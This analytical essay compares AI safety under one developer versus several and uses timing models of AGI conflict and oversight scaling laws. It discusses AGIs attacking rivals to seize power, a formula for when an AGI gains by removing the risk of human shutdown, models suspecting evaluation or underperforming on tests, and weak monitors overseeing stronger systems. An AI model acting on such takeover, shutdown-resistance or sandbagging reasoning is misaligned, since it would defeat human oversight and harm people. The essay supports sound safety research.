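# One AI Developer or Several: Safety and the Balance of Capability Between AI Systems

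## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and researchers who study the dangers of such systems disagree about whether the world would be safer with one very powerful system or several. One argument for several is that they might restrain one another. If no system is much stronger than the rest, the others could resist one that begins to do serious harm. This argument does not specify who should build the systems. Competing companies could build one each, or a single organisation could build them all and deliberately keep them about equally capable.

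Suppose that three AI systems are about to appear, each strong enough to do great damage if nothing opposed it. One company could train all three, or three rival companies could train one each. The systems may be just as strong either way, but different people would decide when to release each system, how long to test it, what data to train it on and which goals to reward. A single company would make these decisions for all three systems together, while each rival would make them separately, watching the other two. The question is whether the single company would do better at keeping the three systems in balance and keeping them safe.

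### Counting developers and counting systems

A developer is the organisation that decides how to train an AI system and what to train it to do. A single developer is one organisation that builds all the most capable systems in a given setting, whether there is one such system or several.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They count the human "stakeholders" and the systems separately and list the humans first, so "single/multi" means one stakeholder and several systems. A stakeholder can be a person, or an institution so well organised that a system could treat it as one person. Replacing stakeholders with developers gives four cases.

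| | One powerful system | Several powerful systems |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Single/single: one company trains one system | Single/multi: one company trains three systems |
| Several developers | Multi/single: three companies share control of one joint system | Multi/multi: three companies train one system each |

The fit is not exact, because a company with millions of customers works for many stakeholders but still decides alone how to train its systems. Critch and Krueger also leave open when an institution is united enough to count as one stakeholder. If a company's directors and engineers disagree about what its three systems are for, the company is still one developer, but it may not act like one person.

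Counting systems is no simpler. Critch and Krueger count programs as separate systems when they run on separate computing units, physical or virtual, with fast connections inside each unit and comparatively slow ones between units. This definition doesn't depend on how similar the programs are. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes 1,000 agents, all running the same model, that together turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. If those agents ran on separate units, they count as 1,000 systems, but it would be odd to expect them to check one another as 1,000 independently built systems might.

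The number of developers and the number of systems can also change over time. Critch and Krueger argue that a world with one stakeholder and one powerful system would not stay that way for long. Outsiders would want a share of control over the system. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, particularly if they had never expected to succeed and so had never decided. They could make money by selling copies of the system, and other research groups, having seen what was possible, would try to build their own. The argument concludes only that these incentives will probably exist. A rule that permitted only one developer would not remove the disagreements or the copying, because both start inside the original organisation.

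### Balance, power and alignment

A capability balance is a state in which no AI system is strong enough to overpower the others. A capability gap is one system's lead over another, measured in test scores or months of progress. A balance can hold despite a gap if the gap is too small or too brief for the stronger system to exploit.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that gaps of that harmless kind are quite likely. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and still could not dominate it. Breakthroughs also take time to turn into power. Hahn and Strassmann discovered uranium fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Meanwhile, a rival needs only the means to resist, which Wu thinks usually take less time to acquire than the means to dominate.

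The nuclear comparison may make the case look stronger than it is, since a bomb needs years of factory building, while a stronger AI system is software that can act as soon as it runs. Wu points out that AI also depends on hardware and energy, and estimates that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, used more than 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human player. This shows that physical limits exist, but it is much less clear how much they would slow a system that already had the use of a large computing centre.

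In a unipolar outcome one AI system holds decisive power, and in a multipolar outcome several do. Both terms refer to the number of systems, not developers. Wu also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. The number of developers matters to whether there is a singleton. Suppose one company has three balanced systems that together hold decisive power. The outcome is multipolar if each system acts on its own account, but if all three do exactly what the company tells them, the company is the single decision-making agency and the world order is a singleton.

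The right description depends on alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developer intends. Alignment is good for people outside the company only as far as the developer's intentions are good, so a perfectly aligned system can still work against the interests of humanity.

### Why anyone would want a balance, and why not

Wu's main claim is that several powerful AI systems would be safer for people than one. The dissertation defines "multi-AI competition" as a situation in which the systems have different goals, each has only part of the world's power, and none can destroy or control the others. It then compares this with rule by a single AI system, under three assumptions about how the systems treat people.

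In the worst case, the systems do not care about people at all. A single ruling system could then wipe out humanity whenever people got in its way. If there were several systems, one might block another's attempt because its rival would gain more from human extinction than it would. The systems might also be too busy with one another to attend to people, who could use the time to recover some strength.

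Even in the best case, where every system is meant to help, AI could be dangerous because human values are hard to state precisely. A system told to make people happy might decide to drug them. If that system ruled alone, its mistake would affect everyone and nothing could reverse it. If it were one of several, the mistake would affect only part of the world, and the other systems could punish it or shut it down under rules that people and systems had agreed on in advance.

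In the case between these extremes, some systems serve human interests and others do so only partly or not at all. People could side with the friendlier ones. Wu concedes that this might end badly but still prefers it, arguing that having a choice is better than having none.

Both halves of the argument have a weakness. In the worst case, Wu counts the ways in which conflict between AI systems would protect people but leaves out the damage it would do. Critch and Krueger consider a war between AI systems that leaves the environment unfit for human life. In the best case, the punishment of an offender is hard to reconcile with the definition, because if no system can destroy or control another, only several acting together could shut one down. The balance therefore protects people only if the systems can combine, and nothing in the set-up ensures that they would combine against the right target.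 Critch and Krueger also mention that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could cause humanity to lose its power.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, came to a less comfortable view of the same choice. Hibbard describes an AI system by its utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score, and assumes that the system picks the actions that it expects to score highest. For a system in private hands the formula might be, in simplified form,

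U(outcome) = Σ c(d) × u_d(outcome),

where u_d is the value that person d places on the outcome, c(d) is the weight that the system gives to that person, and the weights add up to one. A system that served all of humanity could weight everyone equally. A company's system might weight people by the number of shares they own, and in the extreme case one person gets all the weight. Systems with different owners will therefore score the same outcome differently, and this is what brings them into competition.

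Hibbard thinks the result of such competition would be very difficult to predict, and possibly very bad for at least some people. The systems might find it better to cooperate, by pooling what they know about the world or even negotiating a common utility function, much as people make political and economic bargains, but it is hard to be confident that they would. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever controlled it would be greatly tempted to abuse that power. Hibbard calls the choice "a real dilemma". It may never be made deliberately, because companies and nations that fail to agree on one shared system may each build their own, and those close to succeeding may neglect ethics to finish.

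Another worry, besides open conflict, is that competition among many systems would work like evolution and produce an outcome that nobody wanted at the start. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which grew out of a workshop in January 2015, includes this risk. Critch and Krueger treat the choice between one powerful system and several as an open research problem. If people can learn to understand and manage the relations between powerful systems, the systems might keep one another in check. If those relations prove too complex to arrange safely, researchers should advise the world to build only one very powerful system, or none.

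Wu's argument and Hibbard's both look different if a single developer builds all the systems. Hibbard worries about conflict that arises because the systems serve different people. One company could remove that source of conflict by giving its three systems the same weights. But this would also remove most of the restraint Wu hopes for, which arises from different goals, because a system has little reason to obstruct another that is pursuing the same end. The company would also hold much of the power that makes a single system so tempting to abuse.

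Some protection against error would remain. Training can fail to produce the intended goal, so three systems meant to share one might each end up with a slightly different goal. If they go wrong in different ways, two sound systems may be able to stop a faulty third. Homogeneous systems are so alike in data, design or training that they tend to fail in the same way. They offer much less of this protection because a flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

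### The developers of late 2026, and what a single one could change

No single developer builds all the most capable AI systems today. The main developers at the frontier are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, all American. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu rank somewhat lower in the user votes that IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported in November. Each of the four American companies already releases several models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 of them between January and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google sells Gemini 4 Carbon for the hardest work, Hydrogen for fast everyday tasks and Neon for tasks in between. Neon can also direct a group of Hydrogen agents working in parallel. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2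 Astra and Sol* pairs a model for difficult projects with a cheaper one for daily use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are highly homogeneous because they share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

So the present world as a whole is multi/multi, and each large company is a small case of single/multi. But the companies design their ranges of models around price, speed and permitted uses, not so that one model can restrain another.

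A single developer with restraint in mind could choose the timing and strength of every system, holding one back or bringing another forward to keep them level. With no rival to beat, it would feel less pressure to hurry, although investors or a government might still press it to move quickly. Its systems would probably be more similar than those of separate companies, because the same people would build them with the same data and methods. It would also set every system's goals, and could make them identical or deliberately different.

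## A timing model of the first and second powerful AI

A developer that holds one system back until another catches up is trying to shorten the period in which the stronger system has no equal. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much a system could achieve with a head start. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modeled this in *The Polarity Problem*, which they drafted in 2023 for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety.

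In this model, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. Almost any goal would be easier for such a system to reach if nobody could stop it. The first AGI therefore has a motive to disable later ones before they can resist, and the later ones have a motive to prepare a defence. The outcome depends on whether the first AGI's attack or the later ones' defence is ready first.

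### Attack time, defence time and lag

The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it acts autonomously and has the capacity to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the interval between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
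- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently takes away another system's power unless that system has already completed a defence.

Start the clock when the first AGI begins its takeoff. It can strike at TT + AT at the earliest. The second AGI begins LT later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AGI prevails, and the outcome is unipolar, when

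TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

TT appears on both sides, and subtracting it leaves

AT < LT + DT.

So a slow takeoff gives no protection by itself. If takeoff lasts ten years instead of ten days, the attack and the defence both come later by the same amount, so the same side still wins.

This works only if both takeoffs last equally long. If one developer starts two systems on the same day but one takes a month longer to become capable, the extra month has the same effect as a month of lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one possible cause, an "alignment tax", in which the constraints that make a system safe also make it slightly less capable. The safer system would then fall behind.

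The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

1. The first AGI either attacks or pursues other goals, and the second either defends or pursues other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them started first.
4. There are only two AGIs.
5. An attack succeeds if the target has not completed a defence, and otherwise fails.
6. There is only one round of actions.
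7. Each AGI decides without knowing what the other has decided.
8. The AGIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later relax assumptions 1 to 4 and keep the rest. Assumption 5 is restrictive because it excludes relative strength, which Bostrom had argued matters a great deal. In Bostrom's example, two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to reach the point where progress speeds up and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, the other project is still three months short of the speed-up. In the timing model, this advantage matters only if it makes the leader's attack quicker or the other project's defence slower.

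Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a later model could make success a matter of chance. One formula they offer is

P(leader wins) = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the laggard spend on the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage counts. If they spend the same amount, each wins half the time. If the leader spends twice as much and m is 2, it wins four times in five. Keeping two systems equally strong would then not stop one from defeating the other, although the uncertainty might deter a cautious system from trying.

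Assumption 8 may also look odd, since fighting is wasteful and both sides could usually do better with a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it using the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Fearon argued that rational parties may still fight if they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. A laggard that gives up resources in exchange for peace can't be sure the leader won't attack afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow an exception for AGIs designed to tell the truth and keep agreements. A single developer could try to train all its systems that way, but rival developers would each have to trust what the others had done.

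### Releasing two systems at once

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that nobody can assign precise values to these durations, so they work with probabilities. One method uses only the order of the three durations by length. The first AGI is certain to prevail if LT is greater than AT, because it attacks before the second has finished its takeoff. It is also certain to prevail if DT is greater than AT, whatever the lag. For someone who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to be about twice as fast as attack, they give these orderings a total probability of 0.92. The first AGI's chance of prevailing is at least that high, since it may also prevail in some of the remaining cases.

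The other method treats each duration as a normally distributed variable. If the variables are independent, LT + DT − AT is also normal. Its mean is the sum of the means of LT and DT minus the mean of AT, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. The chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance that LT + DT − AT is above zero. The table gives the paper's two examples and two new calculations for a developer that releases a pair of systems together, with standard deviations in brackets.

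| Case | LT | AT | DT | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 1 |
| Slow attack (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |
| No lag, defence faster (new calculation) | 0 | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 0.02 |
| No lag, attack faster (new calculation) | 0 | 3 (1) | 6 (1) | about 0.98 |

In the third row the mean is 3 − 6 = −3 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Zero is therefore 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability that one system prevails is about 0.017. Removing the lag has reduced this probability from near certainty to about one in sixty, but only because defence is faster than attack. If their times were swapped, one system would very likely prevail even though neither had a head start.

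The release would also have to be timed quite precisely. If the units are days, and AT is still 6 and DT still 3, a fixed lag of one day raises the chance of a unipolar outcome to about 0.08, two days to 0.24, three days to 0.5 and five days to 0.92. The developer's margin for error is roughly AT − DT. In the slow-attack example this margin is 27 days, which is why a lag of 15 days does so little harm there.

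### When either system may attack

These figures for simultaneous release still assign one system to attack and the other to defend, though with no lag there is no obvious reason for the roles to fall that way. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on conflict and emerging technology, describes the balance as the attacker's cost compared with the defender's, so 3:1 favours defence and 1:6 favours attack. If either party might strike first, each direction of attack has its own balance, and multiplying the two shows which way the conflict leans overall. In this example, 3:1 times 1:6 is 1:2, which favours attack, so a country that is hard to invade may still face war if its neighbour is very easy to invade.

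Two nearly identical systems from one developer would have about the same balance in each direction, so multiplying the two balances moves the result further from even. A balance of 2:1 becomes 4:1, and 1:2 becomes 1:4. If the systems have different designs, their balances might offset each other, or one system might be much more exposed than the other.

The timing model can also be applied to two possible attackers. Suppose that each system can prepare an attack and a defence in parallel, and that all four times vary independently. One system then prevails with a probability of about 0.03 if AT averages 6 and DT averages 3, and almost certainly if the averages are swapped, which is close to the earlier result. But when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow variable roles, each AGI must choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. If both attack, neither has a defence, and whichever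 finishes first wins, even if a defence would have been quicker to build.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that the leader usually attacks and the laggard usually doesn't, because the leader might strike while the laggard is still preparing. Without a lag, each system has an even chance of striking first. If victory is worth 1 and destruction 0, a system that attacks an attacking opponent can therefore expect 0.5. If defence is faster than attack, the system could defend itself successfully instead, so attacking is better if it values a successful defence at less than 0.5. They expect a power-seeking AGI to value victory far more than any outcome in which its rivals survive. Two equal systems of this kind might therefore both attack, even in a world that favours defence.

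A developer could try to change what its systems value. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AGIs discount the future heavily, so that ruling alone is worth little more than sharing power. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula that shows how strong the effect could be. Saklakov considers one AGI that earns a reward r in each period and faces a probability p, in each period, that people will shut it down. It can pay a one-off cost C to remove that danger for good. With a discount factor γ, where a value near 1 means that the AGI cares about the distant future, its gain from confrontation is

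Δ = (−C + γr / (1 − γ)) − r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, the AI gains from confrontation if the penalty is less than about 49 periods of reward. With γ at 0.9, it does not gain even if there is no penalty, because the reward lost during the takeover outweighs the small risk of shutdown. Saklakov leaves conflict between several AGIs to future work, but the arithmetic is the same if p is the chance that a rival disables the system. The formula assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and a system with such a low γ would be much less useful for long projects. Still, a single developer could lower γ in all its systems at once, while competing developers would have to agree to do so and all accept less useful systems.

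### Which is faster, attack or defence

On balance, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attack to be faster. They rely on cybersecurity research, which finds that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have time to find one. The defender stops the attack only if both find the same flaw, a one-in-ten chance. If both have time to find all ten, the defender can repair every flaw and the attack fails. The advantage may therefore shift to the defender as both sides invest more.

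If they are right about the early stages, the situation they expect is closer to the fourth row of the table than the third, and releasing two systems together would achieve little unless the developer also made defence faster. But the evidence is thin because it comes from conflicts between people using computers, and a fight between AGIs might not be confined to software.

otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider a wider contest, between AI systems that might take over and AI systems that people use to stop them. They propose overlapping defences in cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure, so that one layer can catch what another misses. But an attacker that wins in a single area may need no other victory. A defending system must also obey the law, while its opponent can break into servers or use stolen money to hire people.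 The defender has some advantages of its own, including public trust and the help of the authorities. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic and expects well-behaved AGIs to fail in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them with enough power to mount a defence.

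### Ways to make a balance more likely

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose eight interventions, none of which involves one developer building several systems. The closest is to increase the number of AGI "efforts", or projects, which means more developers. More projects would fill the gaps between levels of capability and so reduce the lag between one AGI and the next. But they doubt that this would make people safer overall, because it would also make it harder for humanity to decide never to build such systems, and harder to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Building several systems within one project might reduce the lag without adding projects, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not make that argument.

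They also suggest making AGIs more heterogeneous. If every system has different weaknesses, an attacker must plan a separate attack on each, which increases AT. Different systems may also gain more from trading with each other, and so would lose more by going to war. But they warn that one alignment method might not work for all the systems. This would be a serious drawback for a single developer, because being able to use one method for every system is among its main advantages.

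Some of the other proposals work differently when there is no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend limiting the resources that AGIs can use, and give an example in which AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51. The attacker narrowly wins, since 100 is less than 50 + 51 = 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, AT becomes 150 and the defender needs only 75 + 51 = 126, so the attack fails. With LT at 0, scarcity no longer helps, because slowing both sides by the same proportion leaves the faster one ahead.

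A defence head start would be more useful. The developer's engineers, perhaps with AI's help, would find and repair a system's weaknesses before releasing it. In the case where attack is faster (AT = 3, DT = 6), reducing DT to 1 would lower the chance of a unipolar outcome from 0.98 to about 0.08. One developer could share each repair among all its systems immediately. But a system that finds a flaw in itself may also have found one in another system built the same way.

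Two further proposals are to keep AGIs from knowing their rivals' capabilities and from knowing which AGI started first. An AGI that thinks it might be behind has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack. A developer that controls every release could keep the release dates secret, but if it builds similar systems, each could estimate the others' capabilities from its own.

The last two proposals are to reduce the rewards of victory, for instance through heavy discounting, and to make a failed attack worse for the attacker, for instance through lost trade. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a failed attacker would lose more in a larger group, since more parties could impose sanctions. An attacker would also have more opponents to defeat. They therefore expect additional AGIs to favour defence, at least when no AGI is sure of its position.

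An experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found the opposite tendency. In each period, language models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as any of them attacked. Having several powers in the game raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points over the baseline. However, the players had no option to build a defence, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a larger group to do. Some increase would also be expected just from adding players. If each player independently attacks with a probability of 10%, war breaks out 19% of the time with two players and 27% with three.

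### Independent systems and systems that share a fate

A balance between several AI systems would not necessarily be good for people, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it probably would be. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats the rest, it has a 10% chance of being on humanity's side. If a large population of AGIs survives, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people could form coalitions with those AGIs, much as small states do with larger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the large population, but accept that a gamble on one AGI might be safer if long wars between AGIs were likely enough.

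The argument depends on the law of large numbers, which applies here only if the systems succeed or fail independently. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If the same data and training work either for all ten or for none, that chance is still 10%. The expected number of aligned systems is one in both cases, but in the second case there is a 10% chance of ten aligned systems and a 90% chance of none.

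This favours independence only if one ally is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned systems, which could be more than one. Suppose each system is 90% likely to share humanity's values, but a single misaligned one is enough for disaster, so all ten must be aligned. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if the systems are independent, and 90% if they are either all aligned or all misaligned. The table extends the calculation to the cases in between. None of these figures is in the paper.

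| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Each 10% likely: independent | Each 10% likely: shared fate | Each 90% likely: independent | Each 90% likely: shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 8 | almost 0% | 10% | 93% | 90% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 10% | 74% | 90% |
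| 10 | almost 0% | 10% | 35% | 90% |

When alignment usually fails, independence is better only if one or two good systems can protect people. When alignment usually succeeds, independence is better if the good systems can contain two bad ones, and worse if they can contain only one or none. With a very large number of independent systems, the share that are aligned will be close to the probability that any one of them is. Independence then makes safety almost certain if that share is enough to protect people, and almost impossible otherwise.

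Actual systems would probably fall between being fully independent and all being aligned or misaligned together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common cause decides the alignment of all ten systems, and that otherwise they are independent. If each system is 10% likely to be aligned, the chance of at least one ally is about 38%. If each is 90% likely to be aligned, the chance that none is misaligned is about 62%. Systems from a single developer would be more similar, so they would probably be more likely to be aligned or misaligned together. But competitors also copy one another, and experiments on shared errors give some idea of how similar their systems already are.

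The number of aligned systems needed depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. If attack is much faster than defence, one misaligned system may be enough to cause disaster, as otto.barten and Martin fear. A developer with reliable methods would then do better to use them for every system than to introduce variety for its own sake. If defence is faster, aligned systems are more likely to survive alongside misaligned ones, and variety becomes more valuable, especially to a developer that doubts its methods.

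But DT is the time an AGI needs to protect itself, and an AGI's safety from its rivals does not protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think their model suits conflicts between AGIs and humans, which they expect to look more like conventional wars. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) compares humanity's possible position with that of chimpanzees, who have no power in the world even though no single person or institution rules it. Several misaligned systems could likewise hold one another in check for a long time while leaving people no power.

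## Whether one developer can set how capable each system is

Releasing two systems on the same day achieves little if one turns out to be much stronger. A single developer could avoid this problem by running several copies of one system, but the copies would share every flaw. A developer that wants some variety as well as balance must build different systems that are about equally capable, which requires predicting how capable each will be.

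### What a developer decides

Before training, the developer chooses the model's size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the training compute, the total amount of calculation used to set them. Larger models trained with more compute are usually more capable. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected tasks and on ratings of its answers, which can strengthen some skills more than others. The developer also decides which tools the model can use, how long it may work on a problem, and who gets access and when. It can change access within a day, even after training has ended and the model's size is fixed.

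In November 2026, Anthropic offered models at four levels of capability. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* describes Fable 5.2 as the model for the hardest technical work and Opus 5.5 as the one Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, with Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as cheaper options. Fable can delegate simpler tasks to the smaller models, and the smaller models can call on Fable when they can't complete a task.

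These levels do not always stay in order. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the October standings on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's top general release. Fable 5.2 retook the lead on most of Anthropic's own tests a few weeks later. Anthropic had full control over Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and still let the cheaper Opus overtake the more expensive Fable. This may not have mattered to Anthropic, since it sells both, but it would matter to a developer relying on a balance of capability between its systems.

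Developers can also try to lower a single skill. ITPro reported that Anthropic had experimented with reducing the cyber capabilities of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, while leaving the rest alone. Anthropic may have done something similar with the 5.2 models. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic weakened it on purpose to stay below a threshold in its safety policy. That is only a guess, but the difference shows that a model's abilities can still fall late in development.

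### What it finds out only afterwards

Skills that nobody planned are the hardest to keep equal across systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, scored 27.6%. The model also improved on robot tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it on, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, call the success of models that nobody built for robots perhaps the most surprising development in physical AI. A developer that had matched Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 at office work would still have found them 25 points apart on RoboDojo.

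The overall pace of progress is also difficult to predict. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's investigation inside the company. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. A developer forecasting capability from compute would therefore have expected roughly half the progress that occurred. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

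A system can also become more useful after release because of what other people connect to it. *The Wealth of Agents* (Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) tested this using language models as simulated developers, which specified and built specialised agents, then refined each one over five rounds. On GAIA, a test of general assistance, no specialist scored above 35% alone. When a coordinating agent split each task into parts and sent each part to a suitable specialist, the group scored 70%. That was 12 percentage points above the median general-purpose system and 3 above the best one, although each general-purpose system had several times a specialist's development budget.

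In another test, adding an agent that scored only 19% by itself raised a group's score from 40% to 53%. The effect depends on the task, and where tasks consisted entirely of web searches, the combined group could do worse than a single developer's system and cost more. A developer that controlled all its agents could test many combinations before release, which rivals could not easily do with one another's products. But it could not test its systems with tools that did not exist yet.

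Test scores may also be too low. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes making capability tests robust to models trained to underperform on them as a very difficult open problem. Even without such training, a system might behave differently if it recognised a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model is holding back, but a developer trying to match two systems needs scores it can trust for both.

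### One model with two levels of access

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, so any difference between them comes from the safeguards. Fable's safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. According to Help Net Security, a weaker model answers these requests instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. Anthropic introduced this design in June and said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Outside the restricted subjects, the safeguards reduce performance very little. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

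Fable gives customers less help with an attack than Mythos does, at least while its safeguards hold. This is a difference in what customers are permitted to do, and it does not make Fable the weaker system for the purpose of a balance between AI systems. If the safeguards failed, or someone with access to the model removed them, Fable would have every skill that Mythos has. Classifiers designed to stop misuse by customers also might not stop a system that pursued goals of its own.

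A developer can still affect the balance between attack and defence by choosing who gets access to a model first. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, who could use it to repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. This is a small version of the head start for defence that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend, and it requires only one model.

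A model's place in Anthropic's range is also a poor guide to how dangerous it could be, because models that differ a lot in price and general ability may hardly differ in one dangerous skill. On a test that asked models to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic says the two are roughly on par at finding vulnerabilities in its other evaluations. Yet Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token (the unit of text that Anthropic charges for) as Opus 5.5.

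Governments also have some control over access to a developer's systems. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that both models were suspended on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier models. If a developer kept three systems in balance by giving each the same access to computers and customers, a government order against one of them could suddenly upset that balance.

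### A weaker system watching a stronger one

Perfect equality may not be necessary if a slightly weaker system can supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of success changes with the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and gave each side an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game exceeds its opponent's by d points, its chance of winning is

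P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

At equal ratings the chance is 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating at an oversight game need not match its general capability. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to understand it, then rises in a straight line with general capability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They checked this on a modified version of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, and then fitted curves for four oversight games. These were Mafia, a party game about identifying a hidden opponent; Debate, in which two sides argue before a judge; Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for a flaw planted in a program; and Wargames, a simulated contest between an AI and its overseer.

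They then considered nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 general Elo points between the first overseer and the strongest system, they estimated these chances of success:

| Oversight game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
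| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. The overseer succeeds much more often in Debate than in the other games, so the result depends heavily on what the overseer has to do. The figures come from fitted curves and fairly artificial games, and an actual developer would have other safeguards besides one model watching another. But only Debate gives the overseer even odds, and even odds are far too low for a system that could do great damage after a single failure.

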